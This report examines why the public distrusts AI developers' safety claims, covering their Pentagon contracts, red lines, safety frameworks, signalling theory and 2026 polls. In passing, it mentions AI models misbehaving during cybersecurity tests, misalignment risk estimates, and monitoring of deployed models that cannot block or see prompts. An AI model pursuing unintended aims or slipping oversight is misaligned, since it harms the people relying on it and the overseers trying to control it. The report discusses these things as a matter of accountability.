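# Public distrust of AI developers' safety claims and the part played by their defence ties

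## What AI developers claim about safety, and what their defence ties are

A few companies train the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nearly all of them say publicly that they take safety seriously, and many people do not believe them. Over the same few years, the largest of these companies have dropped or narrowed their own bans on military work and then become suppliers to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). In 2026, US forces reportedly used one company's models in the war with Iran. Whether the distrust and the military work are connected depends on exactly what the companies have claimed and sold.

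Six developers matter most:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit with the stated purpose of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity.
- Anthropic makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI executives founded it in 2021 because, according to Scientific American, they believed the industry was not taking safety seriously enough.
- Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models.
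- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok and is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, builds its own models and has let outsiders download many of them.
- Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer and also offers models for download.

### Three kinds of safety claim

A safety claim is any public statement by a developer that its systems are safe or that it puts safety first. The term covers very different statements, so one of a company's claims can be true while another is false.

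Developers make factual claims about a model's safety mostly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities, the tests it went through and the remaining risks. They seldom say outright that a model is safe. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its makers did not intend) would cause a catastrophe from very low to low, after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

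To check a rating like that, an outsider would need access to the model, or at least the raw results and a description of the tests detailed enough to repeat them, along with a record of what has gone wrong. Outsiders get some of this. METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced models, examined how far Fable 5.1 could speed up AI research, and Anthropic cites its findings as consistent with the company's own. The misalignment rating, however, rests on Anthropic's own risk report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the documents are but does not test the models, so a good mark would not mean a safe model. In The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Heidy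 Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called it a conflict of interest for companies to report on the risks of their own products.

Safety commitments are safety claims about a developer's future conduct, such as "We will stop if it becomes dangerous", so nobody can yet check whether they are true. Developers publish these commitments in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic (2023) issued an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy. One threshold in the 2025 version was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to describe the most pressing risks from that model pursuing aims of its own and explain how it had reduced them.

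To check a company's promise, an outsider needs its original wording, the measurement that decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and a record of what the company then did. The measurement is the weakest of the three. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The wording can also change, although Anthropic helps by posting its old versions. In October 2024 it disclosed several lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. In the same update it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that hurried testing is worse. Readers may see this as honest reporting or as loosening a rule to fit the breach, but they know about the breach only because the company reported it.

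The strongest promise a safety framework can contain is a pause pledge, a commitment to stop training or releasing models if safeguards are not ready. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where its policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom, but a pause pledge obliges the company to stop when the pledge's conditions are met. Such a pledge remains untested until those conditions occur.

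Developers state limits on how customers may use their models in usage policies and red lines. A usage policy is a set of rules that customers accept as part of the deal, much like terms of service. A red line is narrower and supposedly firmer, since it marks a use that the developer says it will not permit under any contract. Anthropic has two red lines for the Pentagon, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two and adds high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

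Outsiders need to see the contract and some record of actual use, because a developer's public policy may not match what the customer signed. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) states that the company may relax its rules for selected government customers, for instance to allow foreign intelligence analysis, but that its ban on malicious cyber operations remains. However, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California records that by January 2026 the policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations. The two may be consistent if lawful military hacking does not count as malicious, and the public page covers only models at one of Anthropic's lower safety levels, but nobody could have worked out the contract's terms from that page.

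OpenAI's case has a similar gap. Its red line rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract wording it published forbids this only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons (Warren, 2026). OpenAI answers that the real barrier is technical, because it supplies its models only through the cloud and an autonomous weapon would need one on board. That may well be right, but then the protection comes from how OpenAI delivers its models, and the contract clause provides much less of it than a reader of the red line would suppose.

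### The forms a defence tie can take

The clearest tie is a direct contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the sums paid could be far smaller (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract also provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including in the commands that run operations.

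A developer can also reach the military without selling to it, a tie that may not appear in a list of the Pentagon's own contracts with AI developers. Palantir, a data-analysis company and a large Pentagon contractor, supplies the Maven Smart System, which military staff use to sift intelligence and pick targets, and it builds other companies' models into its products. In late 2024, well before Anthropic had its $200 million award, Claude became available on a Palantir platform cleared up to "secret". By public accounts, that made it the first large language model inside classified systems. The model in such a product can be replaced. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier,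 and that its users had since tried newer versions of ChatGPT and Grok.

According to the German broadcaster DW, the US government has three main levels of classification: confidential, secret and top secret. The military keeps them on separate networks, where it also does much of its intelligence work and operational planning. On 1 May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that eight companies would put their technology on these networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The stated purpose was "lawful operational use". Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a model for any legal purpose. The rationale is that the law should set the limits on a military operation and a supplier should have no veto.

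Meta and Mistral are not on the list, but they may still have military customers. Anthropic is missing because it refused the clause. The Pentagon responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, a label that bars a supplier from defence work on security grounds. Other parts of the government kept buying from Anthropic. According to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, the company announced a discount in October 2026 for agencies in all three branches of the federal government, and said it had around 500 federal, state and local bodies as users.

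Investment ties are easier to overlook. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its case against the designation, discloses that Google and Amazon Web Services each own 10% or more of its stock. Both are among the eight companies that supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so the developer that fell out with the Pentagon is partly owned by two Pentagon suppliers. Their shareholdings are not evidence that they had a say in Anthropic's military policy.

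The last form of tie is the advice companies give the government on policy. All four of the 2025 contracts oblige the developers to give the Pentagon feedback on its strategy for adopting AI and to send staff to tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises played out in a meeting room. Google was also to lead seminars on responsible AI. OpenAI expects to join a working group of AI companies, cloud providers and Pentagon officials. The Pentagon has a sensible reason for wanting this advice, because the developers know best what the next models will do and it wants to avoid being surprised. But the arrangement also means that companies selling AI to the Pentagon help it decide how much AI it needs.

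### Why a classified deployment is hard to observe

Ordinary customers usually reach a model over the internet, on servers where the developer can scan requests and block some of them. The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, and the court order describes how each applies to Claude Gov, the version for national security users. Anthropic still trains the model to behave in certain ways. Monitoring software still gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. The usage policy still applies, but as "a purely contractual limit", because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery. The company would have to learn of any violation from someone else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether its tools had played a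 part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

A developer that cannot see how its model is used after delivery can still have a good deal of influence over it, because the effects of training remain in the model. A federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on this ground, by two judges to one, on 25 September 2026. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press story on myMotherLode, quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and might add more, so that a future model would refuse work the Pentagon considered authorised.

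OpenAI states that it runs its own safety software on the Pentagon's deployment, keeps security-cleared staff involved and can verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. If this works as described, OpenAI can see far more than Anthropic could. Google appears to have kept less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) relays a report that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, and Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes a term of the deal that denies Google any right "to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

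Outsiders can confirm very little of this. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the OpenAI amendment that The Intercept obtained. The xAI and Google papers have no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network contracts, which may include one.

Outsiders have been unable to establish whether OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon with a model that seldom refuses requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that one released contract document called for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after Biddle's outlet, The Intercept, had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI maintains that the text was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase and that the final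 contract does not contain it. The Intercept, which is also suing OpenAI over copyright, had asked for final contracts only, and none of the papers carried a draft marking. OpenAI's account may be true, but outsiders still cannot tell, even after a lawsuit and a document release. In July 2026 Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress, too, almost nothing about the eight agreements beyond the words "lawful operational use", and asked for the full text of each.

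### Trust and trustworthiness

Surveys measure trust, which is what people believe about a company, but not trustworthiness, which is whether the company's conduct warrants that belief. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that promotes American competitiveness in AI, in which 60% of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. The question was about AI, and a person can distrust the technology without having any view of the companies. Even a lopsided poll cannot show that a developer breaks its promises. That takes evidence from contracts, test results and, above all, what the company did when keeping its word was against its interests.

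The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic centred on this distinction. The government told the California court that it could not trust the company to protect the integrity of its models, and cited Anthropic's hostile conduct in the press. The judge accepted that the government distrusted Anthropic, but found no evidence that the company could tamper with a deployed model, or any reason to think it would sabotage one. She ruled the designation before her unlawful in August 2026. The appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, thought the government's fear reasonable because of what Anthropic can do in training. It said the company's motives, which it had no reason to doubt, were irrelevant.

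Members of the public are worse placed than either court because they have no record to examine. Someone who cannot see a contract can reasonably decline to believe a company's account of it, even if the account is accurate. The public may therefore have little trust in a trustworthy company, and more reassurance from the company would do little to change that.

How does distrust of AI developers' safety claims arise, and what reasons do people give? How much do defence ties add to the distrust people would have felt anyway over jobs, privacy or the technology itself? Are the safety commitments credible, judged by what the companies have done rather than by public opinion?

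## Theory: why a sincere safety promise can still be disbelieved

Someone who reads a safety claim and cannot check it is in much the same position as someone buying a used car. Only the owner knows whether the car is good or a "lemon", so good cars and lemons have to sell at the same price. The lemons lower that price, and owners of good cars would rather keep them than accept it. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, showed that this can make a market collapse altogether.

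In his example, cars vary evenly in quality from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at exactly its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth less than 1 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth 0.5 to its owner and 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1 for it. Cutting the price doesn't help, because the better of the remaining cars leave the market and the average drops again. At any price p, the cars on offer average p/2 in quality, a buyer values them at 3p/4, and nobody buys.

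Nobody in that example lies. When some sellers do misdescribe their goods, Akerlof argues, the cost includes the honest business they drive out as well as the money cheated buyers lose. He also points out that where buyers judge by an average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group. If people judge AI companies as a group, a developer that spends heavily on safety pays the full cost itself but shares the gain in reputation with careless competitors.

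The comparison is imperfect, since the market for chatbots has not collapsed. People can judge for themselves whether a chatbot writes a decent letter, which keeps the market going even though they cannot see the part of the product that the safety claims are about.

The buyer of a used car finds out its quality within a few months, but buyers may be unable to judge some goods even after using them. Darby and Karni (1973) named these credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. Dulleck and colleagues, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast them with clothes, which a buyer can inspect in the shop, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. Medical treatment is a standard example, since a patient who recovers often can't tell whether the operation was necessary. Protection against rare disasters is an extreme example. If nobody ever uses a model to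 make a biological weapon, the public can't tell from that whether its developer was careful or nobody seriously tried.

Dulleck and colleagues also ran a laboratory market in credence goods. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment improved results greatly, while letting them build a reputation did little. This is a discouraging sign for voluntary promises, which carry liability only where a law imposes it.

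### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be verified (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). Many safety commitments come close to this. A developer can publish one in an afternoon and amend it later, and outsiders may have no way to check it.

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) rejects both the view that cheap talk generally leads people to good outcomes and the view that it is never credible. Its effect depends a lot on how far the speaker and the listener want the same thing. In Farrell's own model, firms decided whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. Talk helped them avoid clashing, but even a small conflict of interest prevented complete coordination.

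A developer and its customers both want a model that doesn't delete the customers' files, so a promise to prevent this is fairly believable without proof. Their interests may diverge when a safeguard would delay a profitable release or lose the developer a contract. People should therefore be most likely to disbelieve pause pledges and red lines, which are promises to give up money. Dishonest developers also make honest ones harder to believe. *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* (Streb and Torrens, 2012) argues that dishonest sellers do a harm missing from Akerlof's account: they reduce language to cheap talk, so an honest seller has no credible way to claim honesty.

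An honest seller can still set itself apart by doing something that a dishonest one would not. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models this with employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. In its example, less productive workers are worth 1 to the employer and more productive ones are worth 2. Getting y units of education costs the less productive worker y and the more productive worker y/2. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. The less productive worker would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, so he does not study. The more productive worker would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 by studying and 1 by not studying, so he studies. Employers are then right to treat education as a sign of productivity, even though in this model it does not make anyone more productive.

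A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would not find it worth doing. This works only if the act is harder for an insincere actor than for a sincere one. Spence notes that if studying were equally hard for more and less productive workers, both would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. A large safety team is a weak signal for the same reason, because a rich developer that cares only about its image can pay for one as easily as a rich developer that is sincere.

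Spence notes that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a company that turns down weapons work may reveal something about its attitude to weapons but very little about how carefully it tests its models for dangerous abilities. Spence was also writing about people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation, whereas the large AI developers release new models every few months. This gives them a reason to keep their word that his job applicants lack, but that reason is weaker where breaches are less likely to be noticed, as may be the case on a classified network.

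### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a developer a 30% chance of being sincere about safety. The Pentagon then offers it a contract with no limits beyond the law. The observer thinks a sincere firm would refuse the contract 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time.

Out of 100 such firms, 30 are sincere, and 24 of those refuse. Of the 70 insincere firms, 14 refuse. Sincere firms therefore make 24 of the 38 refusals, so a refusal raises the observer's belief that the firm is sincere from 30% to about 63%.

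Now suppose that refusing also wins customers who dislike military work, so half of the insincere firms refuse. There are still 24 refusals by sincere firms, but now 35 by insincere ones, so belief that a refusing firm is sincere rises only to 24/59, or 41%. The same refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity when insincere firms have something to gain from it.

| Assumption about who refuses | Belief after a refusal | Belief after an acceptance |
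|---|---|---|
| Sincere 80%, insincere 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Sincere 80%, insincere 50% | 41% | 15% |
| Sincere 20%, insincere 20% | 30% | 30% |

The last row is for an observer who thinks a firm can be entirely serious about safety and still believe in arming its country's forces. To that observer, the contract is no evidence of whether the firm is sincere. Much of the argument over defence ties is about which row applies, and the arithmetic can't settle that. Anthropic's refusal of the any-lawful-use clause in 2026 is the obvious real case, and the refusal's value as evidence depends on what the company stood to lose and gain.

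### What people judge when they decide to trust

The signalling model has only one hidden quality, sincerity, but trust involves more than that. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. Using a product therefore does not prove trust. People cooperate with parties they distrust when they have no alternative or when little is at stake, and many people who use a chatbot for recipes may think badly of the company behind it.

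Mayer and colleagues argue that people base trust on their own general readiness to trust anyone and on three judgements about the other party: its ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in the relevant field, and it does not carry over from one field to another. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do you good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is holding to principles that you yourself find acceptable, so most people would not credit a company with integrity for consistently pursuing profit at all costs.

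A developer can thus be sincere and competent and still fail to win trust, because the listener rejects its principles. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a good example. Anthropic's red lines look like integrity to someone who thinks a supplier should limit how an army uses its product, but they are a reason for distrust to an official who thinks only the law should do that. The official has a serious case, since nobody elected the supplier.

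Benevolence is hard for a distant company to demonstrate. Mayer and colleagues suggest that early in a relationship people rely mainly on integrity, which they can judge from third parties and from whether words match deeds, because evidence of goodwill towards them personally takes time to build up. Most of the public never gets past that early stage with an AI developer, so a mismatch between the developer's words and deeds would be especially damaging. Mayer and colleagues designed their model for two individuals in an organisation, so applying it to millions of people and a company extends it beyond what they tested.

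Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, attributed conflicts over managing risks to the way participatory democracy, amplified by technological and social change, systematically destroys trust, rather than to public ignorance or irrationality. His asymmetry principle holds that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. His evidence concerned nuclear power, a technology that people also associated with weapons and catastrophe. College students rated how much invented news stories about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and they rated the effect of bad news as far greater than that of good news. Slovic reasoned that an accident or a lie is a definite event, whereas good management mostly consists of nothing happening. He added that people tend to find the bearers of bad news more believable, and that distrust keeps people away from experiences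 that might correct it. One good-news story did have a strong effect. It reported that local citizens and environmentalists had received the legal power to shut the plant down.

The asymmetry can be rational. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sincere firms break 2% of their promises and insincere firms break 30%. Insincere firms are 15 times as likely as sincere ones to break a promise, but sincere firms are only 1.4 times as likely as insincere ones to keep one (98% against 70%). A firm would have to keep about eight promises to make up for breaking one.

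Later work supports the asymmetry but qualifies it. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. Cvetkovich and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, and found that the effect of news depended on people's existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad. A new defence contract may therefore do little to change the views of people who already strongly trust or distrust the developer.

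### Promising first and acting later

Wagner, Lutz and Weitz (2009), in *Corporate hypocrisy*, gave consumers a company's statement of its standards of social responsibility and a report of conduct that fell short of them. In the first experiment, people saw more hypocrisy when the statement came before the report than when it came after. A second experiment varied how abstract the statement was, which also affected perceived hypocrisy. In a third, the company warned people in advance that it might fall short, a technique called inoculation. This reduced perceived hypocrisy whichever came first, the statement or the report.

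Wagner, Korschun and Troebs (2020), in *Deconstructing corporate hypocrisy*, trace perceptions of hypocrisy to two separate sources, deceptive practices and mere inconsistency. So a developer that sincerely meant its ban on military work, changed its mind for defensible reasons and announced the change openly could still seem hypocritical.

These experiments predict that a "safety first" developer that later takes defence work will look worse than one that signed the same contract and published its principles afterwards. They also suggest that an early admission ("we may one day supply the military, and on these terms") would have reduced the damage. Both predictions apply only to people who see a contradiction. Defence work plainly contradicts an earlier ban on it, but whether it contradicts "safety first" depends on a person's views. Someone who thinks a well-armed democracy makes the world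 safer would see no inconsistency. The experiments also tested consumers reading about one company's social responsibility, and their results may not hold for a public that has heard about AI and war for years.

### Warning of catastrophe while building the technology

AI developers attract a suspicion that most other industries do not. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies went on building more powerful models. Companies in other industries do not usually warn that their products might kill everyone, and the public has to reconcile that warning with the decision to keep building.

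Critics accuse AI developers of safety-washing, which means using safety language to gain reputation or influence without matching conduct. Some say the warnings are marketing, since investors will conclude that a product that might end civilisation can presumably also automate office work. Others say the warnings are a bid to shape regulation, because licences and compulsory tests have fixed costs that large companies can absorb but start-ups can't. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's Brain research team, made that argument in 2023, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of trying to shape regulation this way in 2025. Both men have had investments in AI companies that strict rules could hurt, so their motives need the same scrutiny as the developers'.

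The charge is plausible, but the warnings also hurt the companies. According to an article in IPS Journal, a magazine of Germany's Friedrich Ebert Foundation, AI developers need more users and permits for data centres, and widespread distrust tends to produce demands for stricter regulation. Better evidence for deciding between the two readings would be the details of the rules a developer supports, particularly whether they would burden it more than its rivals.

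Some developers answered this criticism long before it became common. OpenAI's 2018 charter argued that the organisation had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* argued that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does, that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models, and that a careful developer can influence the standards others follow. If this is right, a company can consistently warn of the danger while building the technology. Developers can make the same argument about defence, saying that the military will buy AI from somebody and had better buy it from a supplier who cares about the limits.

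The argument for having a careful developer at the frontier depends on whether a careful newcomer improves the race more than it speeds it up. Anthropic's history can be used to argue either way. Its founders left a company that had already made this argument, and their departure added another competitor at the frontier, though perhaps also more pressure on the others to publish safety frameworks. An insincere developer would also make the same argument, word for word. That doesn't make it false, but it is cheap talk until the developer has to give something up to be careful, which is why it matters so much that some developers later changed their pause pledges.

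### Four explanations to test

Given these mechanisms, we would expect the public to distrust a "safety first" developer with Pentagon contracts. Some simpler causes would lead us to expect the same, and four rival explanations make different predictions.

**Distrust of powerful firms in general.** People who cannot assess a technology fall back on their view of the institutions behind it. The IPS Journal article cites genetically modified food, which only 27% of Americans thought safe by 2020, down from earlier years, although about 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe. If this is the main cause, people should distrust AI developers about as much as other large companies, whatever the developers have promised, and a new defence contract should hardly change that. But trust in different institutions can go with different views on AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*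 (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative US survey from 2023 and found that people with more trust in government favoured AI regulation, while people with more trust in AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions.

One explanation is that people distrust developers whose actions don't match their promises. If so, trust should fall after any prominent reversal, including one unrelated to the military, and should fall most for the developers that promised most. A company that took defence work without ever having ruled it out should lose relatively little trust.

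**Dislike of military uses** may reduce trust whatever a developer has promised, because people object to the work itself. If so, every developer that supplies the Pentagon should lose trust, including those that never promised to refuse military work, and the loss should be larger for targeting and weapons than for logistics or paperwork. A developer that lifts a ban and then signs a contract triggers both this reaction and the reaction to a broken promise, so researchers cannot separate the two by studying its case. They can separate them with a survey experiment that describes the same contract to everyone and mentions an earlier ban to only half.

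**Party politics.** According to the IPS Journal article, American attitudes to vaccines came to reflect party loyalties during the Covid-19 pandemic. Attitudes to AI developers may have done the same once the Trump administration began to fight with one of them and sign agreements with the others. If so, Democrats and Republicans should react in opposite ways to the same contract or refusal, and the average across both parties could stay the same even if each party's views changed a lot.

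## Surveys of trust in AI companies: how low it is, and the reasons people give

Pollsters often ask Americans whether they trust AI, and less often whether they trust the companies that make it. Hardly any regular poll asks about safety claims or defence work. General polls can still help test the four explanations, because they show how much distrust there was before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in late February 2026, and whether people think worst of the companies that do the most defence work.

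### Levels of trust

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan institute funded mainly by The Pew Charitable Trusts, surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February 2026, just before the refusal. It asked how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38% answered "not too much" and 21% "none", so 59% had little or no confidence. Another 25% had "some", and 8% had more. The share with little or no confidence was also 59% when Pew asked the same question in August 2024.

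Anthropic commissioned a much larger survey, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI's development and use, and no other institution in the survey scored lower (Anthropic, 2026). State and local government got 19%, the federal government and international bodies 20% each, and independent experts 43%. The figure for AI companies is fairly credible, because a company has no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry. However, not all of the results were awkward for Anthropic, which publicly favours compulsory safety testing, as the survey also found strong support for regulation and for holding AI companies legally liable for harm.

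Quinnipiac University in Connecticut polled 1,397 adults by telephone from 19 to 23 March 2026, and one of its questions was closer to Mayer and colleagues' idea of benevolence (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In response, 5% thought the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% thought they did not, and 46% felt they didn't know enough to say. The poll also found that 76% thought businesses were not doing enough to be open about their use of AI.

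Gallup and Bentley University ask about businesses in general, including banks with AI helplines as well as AI developers such as OpenAI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. The fall was sharpest among people under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. These results can't be combined with Pew's and Anthropic's to show a trend, because the surveys asked about different things.

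None of those questions is about safety claims. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) comes closest. It was published by Morning Consult, a polling company that sells brand-tracking data to businesses. On 6 May 2026, the company showed 1,048 adults a list of statements about US AI companies. Only 13% agreed that the companies are "sincerely interested in limiting the potential harms of their products", while about two and a half times as many (33%) agreed that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about AI's risks. The other 87% don't necessarily think the companies are insincere, because people endorse few statements in lists like this. Even the most popular compliment, that AI companies make information easier to get, reached only 31%.

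Trust in AI companies is similar to trust in other big institutions. Morning Consult also asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, and subtracted the share who distrusted each institution from the share who trusted it. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18, news organisations −22 and the federal government −28. In Anthropic's survey, by contrast, the federal government did better than AI companies, probably because the question was different. Someone who thinks the government would use AI badly may still want it, rather than the companies, to decide how the technology develops, since voters can remove a government. Morning Consult's scores are roughly what one would expect if people simply distrust powerful institutions and count AI companies among them.

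### The reasons people give

How people's reasons rank depends heavily on which options the pollster lists. Morning Consult's respondents could agree with any of 16 complaints about AI companies, whereas the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what effect AI would have on 13 areas of life over the next ten years. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results from two rounds of about 1,300 adults each, the first in February and March and the second in June and July.

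| Concern | Agree with the complaint about AI companies (Laughlin) | Expect AI to have a negative effect (Annenberg Public Policy Center) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 39% | 51% |
| Jobs | 38% | 58% |
| Privacy and personal data | 33% | 69% |
| Mass surveillance | 30% | not asked |
| Environment and resources | 29% | 48% |
| Household energy bills | not asked | 38% |
| Children's safety online | not asked | 61% |
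| Weapons or war | not asked | not asked |

Privacy ranks first in one column and below misinformation and jobs in the other. Children's safety is second on Annenberg's list and absent from Morning Consult's. Jobs rank near the top in every survey. In Anthropic's survey, where people could select any number of 20 possible harms, 64% worried about job losses, 56% about people becoming unable to think for themselves and 52% about misinformation. Job loss was the most common fear in every state.

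People worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about losing their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people worried that it might make their own job obsolete. The gap may be realistic, since far more people will see the labour market shrink than will lose a job to AI themselves. It also suggests that distrust of AI companies does not depend on personal harm.

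Quinnipiac found that 65% of respondents opposed a new AI data centre in their community. When it offered opponents three possible reasons, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. These are objections to living near a data centre as much as to technology companies, and they have little to do with whether people believe a company's safety framework.

Military use barely appears in any ranking because the pollsters left it out. The nearest item in Morning Consult's list is that AI companies' products "have been or will be used for mass surveillance". At 30%, it came tenth of the 16 complaints, level with the complaint that the companies have too much influence and only nine points behind the top complaint. The margin of error is about three points, and the complaints from third place to thirteenth are nearly tied. Surveillance was also the fifth most common fear in Anthropic's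 survey, before the Pentagon dispute made it a political issue. Morning Consult's item doesn't mention any government, so some of the people who chose it may have had advertisers or the police in mind.

Quinnipiac did ask about military AI, and about half of respondents opposed its use for choosing targets, but this was a separate policy question, not one of the reasons offered for distrusting companies. Open questions don't limit people to listed answers. When Pew asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 8% robots or science fiction. Pew sorted the answers into 20 named categories, some with less than 1% of the answers, and none was for weapons or the armed forces. People can hold strong views on military AI without thinking of it first, but it is clearly not what most people think of when they hear "AI".

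Some people fear the kind of AI violence that the companies themselves have warned about. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main concern was self-driving lorries taking his job, but who also brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots come back and kill everybody. Only 20% agreed that there is a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation, the joint lowest share for any of the 16 complaints in Morning Consult's list.

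### Distrust before February 2026

Most of the distrust was already there before the dispute. Pew's survey found that 59% lacked confidence in the companies. A few days before Pew finished, from 13 to 16 February, YouGov (2026) found for The Economist that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. In January, Echelon Insights (2026) asked 1,029 registered voters about a range of industries and named AI, cryptocurrency and sports betting as the losers. Public suspicion also predates most of the defence work. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, a collection of polls compiled by a campaign group that wants stricter rules, cites an August 2023 YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

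Developers began to loosen their bans on military work in 2024, and the Pentagon made awards to four of them in July 2025. Gallup found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly was a little higher in 2026 than in 2023 and 2024. Pew's total of 59% was the same a year before the awards and seven months after them. These results suggest that the loosened bans and the awards did not greatly damage trust in the industry.

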